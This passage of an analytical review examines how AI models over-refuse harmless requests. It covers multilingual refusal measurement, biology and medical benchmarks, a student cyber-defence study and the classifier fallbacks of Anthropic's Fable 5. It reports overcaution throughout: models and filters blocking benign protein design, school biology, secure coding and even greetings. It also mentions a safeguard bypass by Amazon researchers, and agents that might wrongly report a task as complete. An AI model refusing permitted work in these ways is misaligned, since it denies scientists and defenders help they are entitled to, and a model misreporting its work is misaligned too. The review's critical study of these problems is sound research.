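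Judge models have their own errors. Aziz and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o mini, with human labels on 600 replies in low-resource languages. The judge caught 114 of 127 real refusals but also labelled 32 of 473 other replies as refusals. If $t$ is the share of real refusals that a judge catches, $f$ is the share of other replies that it wrongly flags, and $r$ is the true refusal rate, the measured rate is

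$$q = t\,r + f\,(1-r), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

With $t = 0.898$ and $f = 0.068$, the measured average refusal rate of 9.8% for harmless prompts in low-resource languages falls to about 3.7%, so more than half of the apparent refusals could be judging errors. Qwen's 39.8% rate in Yoruba doesn't change, because at that rate the missed refusals and false alarms cancel out.

This correction is rough because the 600 replies included answers to harmful prompts, which may be harder to label. The false alarm rate must also vary by language and model. Gemma's measured rate in Swahili was 1.0%, so the judge can't have wrongly flagged 6.8% of its replies there.

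Another judge moved the estimate in the opposite direction. Aziz and colleagues relabelled the same replies with Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, and the gap between Qwen's refusal rates on harmless prompts in high- and low-resource languages more than doubled. The measured rate rose by an average of 1.1 points in high-resource languages and 12.0 points in the four low-resource languages tested. In Burmese, it rose from 8.4% to 26.8%.

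Accuracy also falls on tasks other than identifying refusals. Zhang and colleagues tested their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on human-labelled social media posts. It was 90.3% accurate at recognising a source of stress in English and 82.3% after machine translation into Swahili, though translation errors may account for some of the drop. The two judging steps in their main study labelled stereotypes, sentiment and similarity, but not refusals, so the count of zero refusals in Swahili depends on how reliably they identified refusals by other means.

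### Weak language ability mistaken for damage

A model that can't read a question may give a reply that looks like a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) separates such replies from refusals by adding a label for those in which the model says it can't recognise or read the language. When a small Qwen model didn't use a tool it had been offered, only about a fifth of its replies were refusals, while roughly three quarters showed that it couldn't read the request or had misunderstood it. There were few such replies, and the requests were harmful, but mistaking a failure to understand for a refusal can also affect a count of false refusals.

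Some of the Yoruba result may have little to do with safety training. Aziz and colleagues told their judge to count a reply as a refusal if it says the model can't help, so "I'm sorry, I don't understand this language" might count as one.

Azime and colleagues use the term "incidental non-assistance" for replies that fail to help because they are garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. On their 100-point scale for language quality, Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.1 in English and 8.4 in the African languages. GPT-5.6 Luna, a stronger model, scored 99.0 in English and 86.2 in the African languages.

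Poor answers are also a much bigger problem than refusals in HealMed. Across ten models, 10.3% of written answers in English scored below 3 out of 5, compared with 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. Nearly a third of the Zulu answers were in the wrong language or mixed languages. GPT-5.4 did about equally well in high- and low-resource languages, so the gap isn't inevitable.

None of this shows that safety training caused the poor answers. The models may never have learned much Zulu, in which case the gap existed before safety training, unlike the drop in Latvian performance, which came after refusal training.

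### Reward models near chance

In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue that preference tuning can't work properly in low-resource languages. They cite earlier tests in which reward models picked the better of two replies 63% to 66% of the time in high-resource languages but 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource ones, no better than chance.

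If a reward model is right with probability $p$, the share of comparisons it gets right exceeds the share it gets wrong by $2p - 1$. This margin is 26 to 32 percentage points in the high-resource languages and between −2 and zero in the low-resource ones. Training on the reward model's choices in the low-resource languages would give a model almost no reliable guidance about what to refuse or answer. Its behaviour in those languages would depend mostly on what carries over from other languages, which could make it refuse too often or too rarely. Lucas and colleagues say that the reward-model figures need replication in more languages.

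Lucas and colleagues' most vivid example of a false refusal is less reliable. In it, a student who asks in Javanese about Indonesia's 1965–66 mass killings gets no help, while an English speaker gets a full answer. They attribute this to GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another, and cite a study from 2024, before GPT-5 existed.

They make a stronger case for better measurement. Only 18 of the 207 safety studies they reviewed meaningfully tested low-resource languages. They want developers to publish false refusal rates for each of about 20 to 25 languages, using matched prompts and fluent human reviewers. Developers would also report the gap between English and each other language, and the largest gap.

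Published scores for each language can hide differences in how often safety classifiers block questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists results for languages including Swahili and Yoruba, but excludes questions that its safety classifiers blocked or that went unanswered. If the classifiers blocked more questions in Yoruba than in German, the scores wouldn't show it. The exclusions make up at most 1.7% of the questions behind any score, so a difference on this test would be small.

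## Audits of medical and biological questions

Some recent commercial models rarely refuse everyday questions in any language, but several of them often refuse harmless questions about biology and medicine. Refusals depend heavily on the topic and the task. A model can answer nearly every prompt in one set of harmless biology questions but refuse most of another, and two models with the same overall refusal rate can be unhelpful to quite different specialists.

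### Similar totals, opposite profiles

*Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of health prompts that models should answer but tend to refuse. The researchers used Kimi K2, an open model with few safety restrictions, to rewrite 2,306 harmful health requests from seven existing collections into 39,886 prompts meant to be harmless. They kept the 31,920 that at least four of seven safety classifiers labeled harmless.

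Zhang and colleagues tested 30 models on the collection and built a "Hard" set of 1,000 prompts that at least ten of the models had refused. The table shows two models' refusal rates on that set. The number of prompts in each row is inferred from the published percentages.

| Topic | Prompts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical harm | 121 | 76.0% | 27.3% |
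| Drug abuse | 75 | 69.3% | 46.7% |
| Health privacy | 176 | 65.3% | 35.2% |
| Self-harm | 71 | 57.7% | 47.9% |
| Medical misinformation | 180 | 40.6% | 50.0% |
| Unqualified medical advice | 110 | 39.1% | 58.2% |
| Mental abuse | 267 | 30.3% | 63.3% |
| **All topics** | 1,000 | 49.7% | 48.7% |

Claude's and Gemini's totals differ by one point. Yet a toxicologist would probably get far more refusals from Claude, and a therapist asking about manipulative relationships would probably get far more from Gemini. The gaps are 49 points (about ±11) on biological and chemical topics and 33 points (about ±8) on mental abuse, both well outside the margin of error. The small difference in totals also depends on the mix of topics. If every topic counted equally, Claude's average would be 54.1% and Gemini's 46.9%.

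As with the hard part of OR-Bench, these rates don't describe ordinary use. At least ten of the 30 models refused each prompt, so the average refusal rate across the models had to be at least 33%, and it is 42%. Comparing two models on the same topic is safer than treating either model's rate as an estimate of what users experience.

Zhang and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for phrases typical of refusals, a method that greatly overcounted GPT-5 mini's refusals in Jordan's tests. The 74.2% refusal rate they report for that model on the Hard set is therefore probably too high.

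Some of the prompts may deserve a refusal, because Zhang and colleagues told Kimi K2 to rewrite each harmful request, keeping its original intention but avoiding language that could trigger moderation. One prompt that 15 models refused asks how to alter the colours in skin images to support an "illusory melanocytic story", which sounds like a request to help fake signs of melanoma. Human annotators checked the topics of 196 of the original requests, but not whether the rewritten prompts were harmless. Grok-4 later sorted the Hard prompts by intent and labelled some of them malicious.

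### Thinner answers to plainer questions

Patients who get an answer may still get a less useful one. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the medical substance of an answer changes with the way the user writes. They wrote each of 60 low-risk questions, on subjects such as the age limits for the HPV vaccine, in English and Chinese and in formal and colloquial style. They also varied the signs of health literacy, meaning how well the user seems to understand medical information. The high-literacy versions used accurate medical terms and a clear structure, while the low-literacy versions expressed the same need in looser, less technical language. Each version came with three kinds of opening and three framings, such as a mention of an official guideline, for a total of 4,320 prompts.

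The five models tested almost never deflected a question or padded an answer with disclaimers. A judge model used a checklist for each question to score how much key content the answer left out, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Low-literacy wording raised this score in all five models, by an average of 0.117 points. Colloquial style made almost no difference, so the models seem to react to signs of limited medical knowledge rather than to informality. The effect of language varied by model.

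The literacy effect is consistent but small. The gap between the average scores of the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, is 0.79 points, nearly seven times as large. In English, citing an official guideline in the question raised the score by 0.116 points, about as much as low-literacy wording lowered it. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers, so users lost completeness and practical advice rather than accuracy.

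The study doesn't establish a cause, and it gives little reason to suspect safety training. Excessive caution would probably have produced more disclaimers or referrals to a doctor, but both were rare. One explanation Xu and colleagues suggest is that a model might treat a simple question as a request for a simple answer and leave out too much.

They also tried instructing the models to keep the medical content the same however the user writes. This improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score by 0.184 points, more than the literacy effect, but made DeepSeek V4 Pro's worse by 0.054. These averages cover all wordings, so the instruction may have made Claude's answers fuller for everyone without narrowing the gap between users.

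### Matched triples and Youden's J

For researchers in biology, open refusal is a much larger problem. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about designing and analysing proteins. The prompts form 47 matched triples, each of which sets the same task for proteins at three levels of risk:

- A benign target is a human protein with no biosecurity warning attached.
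- A borderline target comes from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory (biosafety level 3) or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
- A dual-use target is a toxin, or comes from an organism that US law controls as a "select agent" or that requires the highest level of containment.

In one triple, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The benign target is EGFR, a human protein that several cancer drugs act on. The borderline target is a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use target is a bacterial toxin.

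Each model answered every prompt five times, and judge models classified the answers. The refusal rates below include both open refusals and replies that deflected or changed the task. To measure how well a model separates the levels of risk, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

$$J = r_{\text{dual-use}} - r_{\text{benign}}$$

Here $r$ is the refusal rate at each level. J is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often, including one that refuses everything or nothing.

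| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
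| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 |

Of the 19 models, Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall refusal rate, but it barely distinguishes a human protein from a dangerous toxin. Grok 4.20 has the highest J, though it ranks only seventh by overall refusal rate.

The three versions of Claude Opus show that a model can become worse at telling dual-use prompts from benign ones as it becomes stricter. Opus 4.5 refused all dual-use prompts and 32.9% of benign ones, so its J was 1.000 − 0.329 = 0.671. Opus 4.7 also refused all dual-use prompts but refused 76.6% of benign ones, so its J was only 0.234. Judged by the majority of its five answers, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused.

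J gives equal weight to refusing a benign prompt and answering a dual-use one, which few developers would accept. Opus 4.5 refused every dual-use prompt and Grok 4.20 answered 18.3% of them, but Grok 4.20's refusal rate on benign prompts was 29.9 points lower. If both kinds of prompt were equally common, Opus 4.5 would be the better choice for anyone who thinks answering a dual-use prompt is more than about 1.6 times as bad as refusing a benign one (29.9 / 18.3). No weighting of these two errors favours Opus 4.7 over Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7 might still suit a developer who wants more refusals of borderline prompts, because its refusal rate on those was 4.3 points higher.

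J also counts answering a dual-use prompt as an error, which is debatable because a protein that binds to a toxin could be an antidote. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote a separate set of 15 prompts with openly harmful aims. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused only 17.0% of the dual-use prompts but 96.0% of the openly harmful ones. When J is calculated with the openly harmful prompts instead, the model's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92, second only to Grok 4.20's.

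The triples are not perfectly matched either. In the binding example, the dual-use prompt describes its target as a "select agent", and the benign and dual-use versions name different software. A filter could therefore get a high J by reacting to a few words rather than to the biology.

### Refusals by type of task

The average for benign prompts hides large differences between kinds of research. These are the combined refusal rates of the four Claude models (the three Opus versions and Sonnet 4.6) when the target was a harmless human protein:

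| Task | Benign prompts | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's structure | 5 | 10.1% |
| Designing a laboratory protocol | 5 | 25.0% |
| Writing analysis scripts | 5 | 27.0% |
| Designing a binding protein | 9 | 33.9% |
| Designing a new protein from scratch | 6 | 39.2% |
| Designing a protein sequence | 6 | 48.3% |
| Designing an enzyme | 8 | 83.6% |
| Making a protein more stable | 3 | 100.0% |

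These models would have been nearly useless to an enzyme engineer but would seldom have refused a structural biologist. The combined refusal rate for benign prompts, 43.8%, does not show this difference. Each task's rate comes from repeated runs of only three to nine prompts, so the contrast between structure prediction and enzyme design is more reliable than the exact order of the tasks in between.

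Weidener and colleagues ranked the tasks before the test by how directly someone could use the output. Refusal rates broadly followed that ranking. They report a rank correlation of 0.976, although the rates they published give 0.88. A filter that reacted to words such as "enzyme" might produce this pattern, but one that looked only for the names of dangerous organisms wouldn't, since all the targets were human proteins.

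The users affected differed from model to model. Across all three levels of risk, GPT-5.5 refused 97% of the scripting prompts and 57% of the structure prediction prompts, while the three older Claude models refused about 48% of the scripting prompts. At the borderline level, the four Claude models refused 35% of the scripting prompts and every prompt for every other task. A bioinformatician who needed scripts for tuberculosis data would therefore have been better off with Claude, even though three of its four versions refused more prompts overall than GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.7 refused far more.

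### Filter refusals and model refusals

An auditor looking for the cause of these refusals has to know whether the model or the provider's safety classifier made them. RefusalBench gives only indirect evidence of this. The judges labeled 2,218 of the 2,223 refusals by Claude models "safety policy", which suggests a standard message from a filter rather than a separate decision about each prompt. Weidener and colleagues also varied the system prompt on 36 of the prompts. Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate ranged from zero to 86.7%, while Opus 4.7's changed by only 5.6 points. When the system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher, Sonnet 4.6 refused 61.7% of the benign prompts, compared with 41.7% with no system prompt, although this test covered just 12 benign prompts.

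Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds of refusal separately in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. They tested AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and use software tools and data files. The benchmark has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that look like ordinary research but conceal a biosecurity hazard. One routine task calls for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which researchers developing an antivenom might want.

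Wintermute and colleagues tested ten models in 16 combinations with agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks with a concealed hazard. Almost every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, so its J would be negative if the concealed-hazard tasks took the place of dual-use prompts. The true refusal rates may be somewhat higher, because about a tenth of the runs produced no usable result and the researchers counted those runs as not blocked.

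In most combinations, the provider's filter accounted for most of the refusals. Let $f$ be the share of tasks that the filter blocks, and let $m$ be the share of the remaining tasks that the model itself refuses. The total refusal rate is

$$R = f + (1-f)\,m$$

For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model refused another 4%, so $R$ is 44%. Only 60% of the tasks reached the model, so $m$ is 0.04/0.60, or about 6.7%.

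As with Opus 5 and its classifier, GPT-5.5 might have refused some of the blocked tasks even without the filter. If it would have refused a share $q$ of them, removing the filter would lower the refusal rate by $f(1-q)$. The filter caused about 37 of the 44 points if $q$ is 6.7%, and 20 if $q$ is 50%.

Refusal rates on routine and hazardous tasks were closely correlated (0.91) across the 16 combinations. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that both depend on the wording of the request. The correlation is weak evidence, because a strict system refuses more of everything, whatever triggers its refusals. The 16 combinations also come from only four companies, and half use Claude models. The systems refused routine tasks, whose descriptions contain many alarming words, more often than tasks with a real but concealed hazard, which is stronger evidence that refusals depend on wording.

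The researchers then asked the agents to judge whether each task should go ahead, rather than to carry it out. GPT-5.5 and the Grok models recognised between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% when they were just given the task. Wintermute and colleagues see this as a preliminary sign that reasoning could improve on filters. But under this instruction GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of routine tasks, up from 4%. That 20% amounts to a third of the routine tasks that got past the filter.

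Better filters may be a more promising remedy. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares two input filters on 300 harmless prompts about proteins. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, blocked 11.3% of them, while the biology-specific BioSafe-Guard blocked 1.0%. BioSafe-Guard lowered scores on multiple-choice biology questions by at most 0.8 points. A safety reminder added to the prompt cut a Llama model's accuracy on those questions from 46.7% to 36.6%. That is a substantial loss, though a general decline in the model's ability would produce the same drop.

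### Harmless questions close to dangerous ones

Other evidence suggests that most models have no general problem with biology. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, had 15 specialists write 542 prompts and tested 52 models on them, mostly between April and July 2026. The prompts fall into three sets:

- 249 prompts concern catastrophic risks, and the researchers think that models should refuse them for everyone except vetted safety testers.
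- 149 prompts concern dual-use research, which the researchers would open to verified scientists but not to the general public.
- 144 prompts concern related biology that any user should be able to ask about, such as how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection.

Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 permitted prompts. The main exceptions were Claude models, with Sonnet 4.6 answering 76.3%, Opus 4.7 78.7%, and several others between 86.3% and 89.4%. The refusals clustered in ten themes, such as virology and biosafety, that the researchers deliberately placed close to dangerous subjects. These themes contain only 60 prompts. Sonnet 4.6 refused the equivalent of about 34 permitted prompts. If all of those refusals fell in the ten themes, it refused 57% of the prompts there and none in the rest of biology.

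The results differ sharply from those for protein design. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench and 44% of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal, but no more than about 2% of the permitted prompts in BioTIER. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Sonnet 4.6 in RefusalBench, but slightly fewer in BioTIER. The most likely reason is that BioTIER's permitted prompts are mostly short and conceptual, while the other two benchmarks ask a model to do practical research. The same model could therefore refuse an engineer designing a protein far more often than a student revising for an exam.

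The results also go out of date quickly. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May and again on 2 July. On the catastrophic and dual-use prompts combined, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Only Claude Opus 4.8's rate stayed the same. Filters can change even faster. According to bede.im, in a single week Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

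Gemini's change between May and July is the closest these audits come to a before-and-after experiment. In May, none of its refusals came from the provider's filter, and in July almost all of them did. Its refusals of risky prompts rose by 28 points, while its answers to permitted prompts changed by no more than about 2 points. This is good evidence that a developer can add a filter without blocking ordinary biology questions. But Google may also have changed the model in other ways, and BioTIER's permitted prompts could miss a loss of help with the kind of practical research that RefusalBench measures.

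### Refusals that developers may intend

Some of the refusals in these audits may be deliberate. Wintermute and colleagues state that their routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that each developer may set its own threshold. A task from a respectable published study can still teach a technique that an attacker could use. A developer that fears a catastrophe may reasonably refuse thousands of honest users to stop one attacker, as the calculation in the section on causes showed. Anthropic kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology even when it loosened Fable 5's filter (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

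Knowing that a user is a scientist does not establish that a request is safe to answer. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development.

An intended refusal can still seriously hinder a legitimate user. BioTIER's dual-use set includes requests for help with biosafety documents, which laboratories have to write, and with animal models of severe human diseases. Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the catastrophic and dual-use prompts combined, so it must have refused at least 90% of the dual-use ones. Marshall and colleagues count those refusals as correct for the general public but would want verified virologists to get answers. They acknowledge that verified access is hard to run safely, because people can share accounts and a company can verify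 someone's identity more easily than their intentions.

The dual-use defence is most convincing for the borderline and dual-use prompts in RefusalBench. It is less convincing for refusals of enzyme design with human proteins, unless the developer considers the technique itself dangerous. It can't easily explain why GPT-5.5 refused benign prompts more often than borderline ones (57.9% compared with 51.9%), since no sensible policy is stricter about human proteins than about proteins from dangerous bacteria. It also doesn't explain what Opus 4.7's extra refusals of benign prompts achieved, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt. Those refusals might have made the model harder to trick, but RefusalBench did not test that.

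Several of the researchers work for firms that sell AI tools to biologists, and strict filters on the underlying models can hurt those firms' business. Weidener and colleagues all work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, and Wintermute and several co-authors work for American Wetware or LatchBio. Marshall and colleagues work for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Several AI companies helped fund BioTIER but had no part in its design or analysis. Weidener and colleagues published all 141 of their main prompts, so anyone can check whether "benign" is a fair description. Wintermute and colleagues released only two of their 107 tasks, for security reasons, so outsiders have to take their word that the other 60 routine tasks are ones a model should normally accept.

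## Records from real use in security work and biology

Benchmarks can show which harmless requests a model refuses, but researchers choose the prompts and how many of each kind to include. Records from real use contain the requests people actually make, as often as they make them, so they can show how much of a profession's ordinary work a safety intervention disrupts.

Records from real use are harder to interpret than tests with matched prompts, because two groups of real requests may differ in many ways at once. Companies hold most of the logs and decide which figures to publish. The records also leave out anyone who stopped using a model after it refused to help. The evidence below comes from a student competition, Anthropic's figures on Claude Fable 5, and that model's users.

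### A student cyber-defence competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams keep a computer network running while professionals attack it. Campbell and colleagues analysed 2,390 conversations from the competition, using three models from 2024. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The rates varied far more by task:

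| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing openings that an attacker could use) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues don't report how many prompts each task had, so the 43.8% refusal rate could mean as few as seven refusals out of 16. The tasks with high refusal rates probably had few prompts, because knowing the task barely helped predict whether a model would refuse (an AUC of 0.569, where 0.5 is chance).

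The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained one of 11 attack words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups "semantically equivalent", but they didn't match prompts across the groups, and a student who writes "payload" is probably asking for something different from one who doesn't. The published rates are consistent with the models refusing 36 of 118 prompts that contained an attack word. The other 255 refusals, seven eighths of the total, were for prompts without these words.

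Campbell and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the refusals. A classifier using attack words and statements of authorization had an AUC of 0.572, while one using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) had an AUC of 0.827. Refused prompts also clustered. The models refused 32.7% of the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered one. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to how close a prompt's meaning is to harmful content rather than to single words, which fits the theory that refusal spreads between similar prompts.

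The low figure for keywords is weaker evidence than it looks. For a feature that is either present or absent,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t - f}{2}$$

where $t$ is the share of refused prompts that have the feature and $f$ is the share of answered prompts that have it. For attack words, $t$ is 36/291, or 12.4%, and $f$ is 82/2,099, or 3.9%, so the AUC is only 0.54. A word could nearly triple the chance of a refusal and still score close to 0.5, because so few prompts contain it. The embeddings do show that content matters, but they capture subject, task and wording together, so they can't show which of these the models reacted to.

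The models refused more often when students said their work was authorized. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned, for example, the competition or being on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such a statement marks a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate it with attackers, who make the same claim. But students may also have mentioned their authorization more often when they knew a request sounded suspicious.

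The 50% refusal rate for prompts with both an attack word and a statement of authorization appears to rest on only ten prompts. A follow-up test also leaves it unclear whether the statements cause refusals. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statements from refused prompts and tried again, the refusal rate for the group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. If they retried only the refused prompts, the rate could not have risen, and the model might have answered some of them on a second attempt even with the statements left in.

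Some of the refusals may also have been reasonable. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The student said it was for a competition try-out, but a model has no way to check that.

### Errors in counting the refusals

Campbell and colleagues counted refusals by searching the replies for set phrases. To check the search, three of them labelled 200 replies by hand. The search marked 50% as refusals, the labellers marked 35%, and the two methods agreed on 80%. These figures imply that the search wrongly flagged 35 replies and missed five real refusals.

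Campbell and colleagues infer that their published rates are upper limits, but this doesn't follow. The search flagged half of the 200 replies and only 12.2% of all conversations, so the hand-labelled sample must have contained an unusually large share of flagged replies. If 65% of flagged replies and 5% of unflagged ones are real refusals, the true rate is

$$0.65 \times 12.2\% + 0.05 \times 87.8\% \approx 12.3\%$$

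This is almost the same as the published rate, although the 5% is based on only five replies. But the errors probably weren't spread evenly over the tasks. The search included the phrase "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might contain, so the rate for malware analysis could be too high.

The study is still good evidence that models from 2024 refused a noticeable share of legitimate security work, but much weaker evidence about how the refusals were divided among tasks. It also doesn't show how much the refusals hurt the students, because Campbell and colleagues describe a comparison of each team's refusal rate with its competition score but don't report the result.

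### Under 5% of sessions, but almost all of biology

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of approved users. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8, but in August it confirmed that the classifier had blocked almost all biology queries.

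Both can be true if few sessions involve biology. Let $w$ be the share of sessions that do, $f_b$ the share of those sessions with a fallback, and $f_o$ the share of all other sessions with one. The overall share is

$$F = w f_b + (1 - w) f_o$$

Suppose that 3% of sessions involve biology and 95% of these have a fallback, compared with 1% of other sessions. Then $F$ is 2.85% + 0.97%, or about 3.8%, which is under 5%. Anthropic's two statements also limit $w$. If $f_b$ is 95% and $F$ is below 5%, biology can't make up more than about 5.3% of sessions.

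Fable 5's hidden limits on requests about building frontier AI models drew an even louder protest, though they affected an even smaller share of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) gives an estimate of 0.03%. For a researcher who builds such models, the limits could affect much of the working day. When Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

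Anthropic's 5% figure counts correct and mistaken flags together and divides them by all sessions, most of which have nothing to do with restricted subjects. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief mistook it for a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a filter flags.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* comes closer to measuring a real false-positive rate. Its unnamed author gave Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and gave Opus 4.8 the same 120 questions as a control.

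| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered every question, including the blocked ones, such as why natural selection favours tall giraffes and how long muscles take to recover after intense exercise. The overall rate of 36% means little, because it depends on which subjects the author picked. With so few questions, the gap between school biology and virology could also be chance. But 15 blocks out of 15 is strong evidence that the launch filter stopped most school biology, and it agrees with Anthropic's account. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a similar result for simple questions about types of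 cancer and how cancer misinformation spreads.

According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5 fell back on his first message, a greeting. This is a single report, but a filter that reads stored files and memory as well as the message, as those on Opus 5 do, could produce this result by reacting to a scientist's disease models rather than to the greeting.

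A mistaken block does more harm in automated work. In the test with exam questions, a block appeared as an error in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the author warns that one such error can halt a larger job involving several AI agents. Campbell and colleagues raise a related worry about agents that defend networks. A person can try again after a refusal, but an agent may leave a system exposed and report that the task is complete.

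### What security researchers objected to

Within a day of the launch, security researchers complained that the filter caught ordinary programming. Franceschi-Bicchierai reports in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* that one wrote that even asking for a code review set it off. InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who said that Fable rejected tasks as harmless as reading a blog post, and Matt Suiche of the startup Tolmo, who said that asking for secure code was enough to get a weaker model. The practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said that terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a publicly known software flaw, often triggered a fallback in the firm's own tests.

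Complaints can't show how common a problem is, because people whose requests go through have no reason to post about it. They can show which kinds of work the filter caught, and here they agree with a scheme that Anthropic published after the model's return in July. It sorts security requests into four classes:

- Prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders, and the classifiers should block all of them.
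- High-risk dual-use work includes penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's system with permission. Anthropic expected to block this too until it had better ways to identify approved users.
- Low-risk dual-use work includes finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic meant to allow much of it but acknowledged that it still blocked a large fraction.
- Benign work includes secure coding, debugging and incident response. Any block here is likely to be a false positive.

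Under this scheme, a penetration tester who lost access to Fable 5 was affected as Anthropic intended. A programmer who asked for secure code was affected by mistake, though Anthropic had knowingly made such mistakes more likely. The benign class also includes reverse engineering malware and configuring firewalls for defense, which are close to malware analysis and system hardening, the two tasks with the highest refusal rates in the student competition.

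The cyber filter let through all the computer security questions in the exam test, which suggests that it reacted more to practical work than to factual questions. The launch filter for biology blocked both kinds of request.

### Revisions from July to November

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. The filters then changed several times:

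| Change in 2026 | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| July: new cyber classifier | Blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but flags more harmless coding and debugging |
| August: narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September: Fable 5.1 may look for software flaws | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session |
| November: Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 (60% fewer in cybersecurity, 40% fewer in biology) |

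The July change is the clearest case of a safety intervention increasing the harm to one group. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) admits that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often but gives no figure. It also plays down the danger the classifier was meant to stop. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report, and every model tested could write the one piece of attack code. Anthropic described the work as routine defence. By Anthropic's account, programmers therefore got more false alarms in return for little direct protection, although the new classifier did address the concern that had led the government to act.

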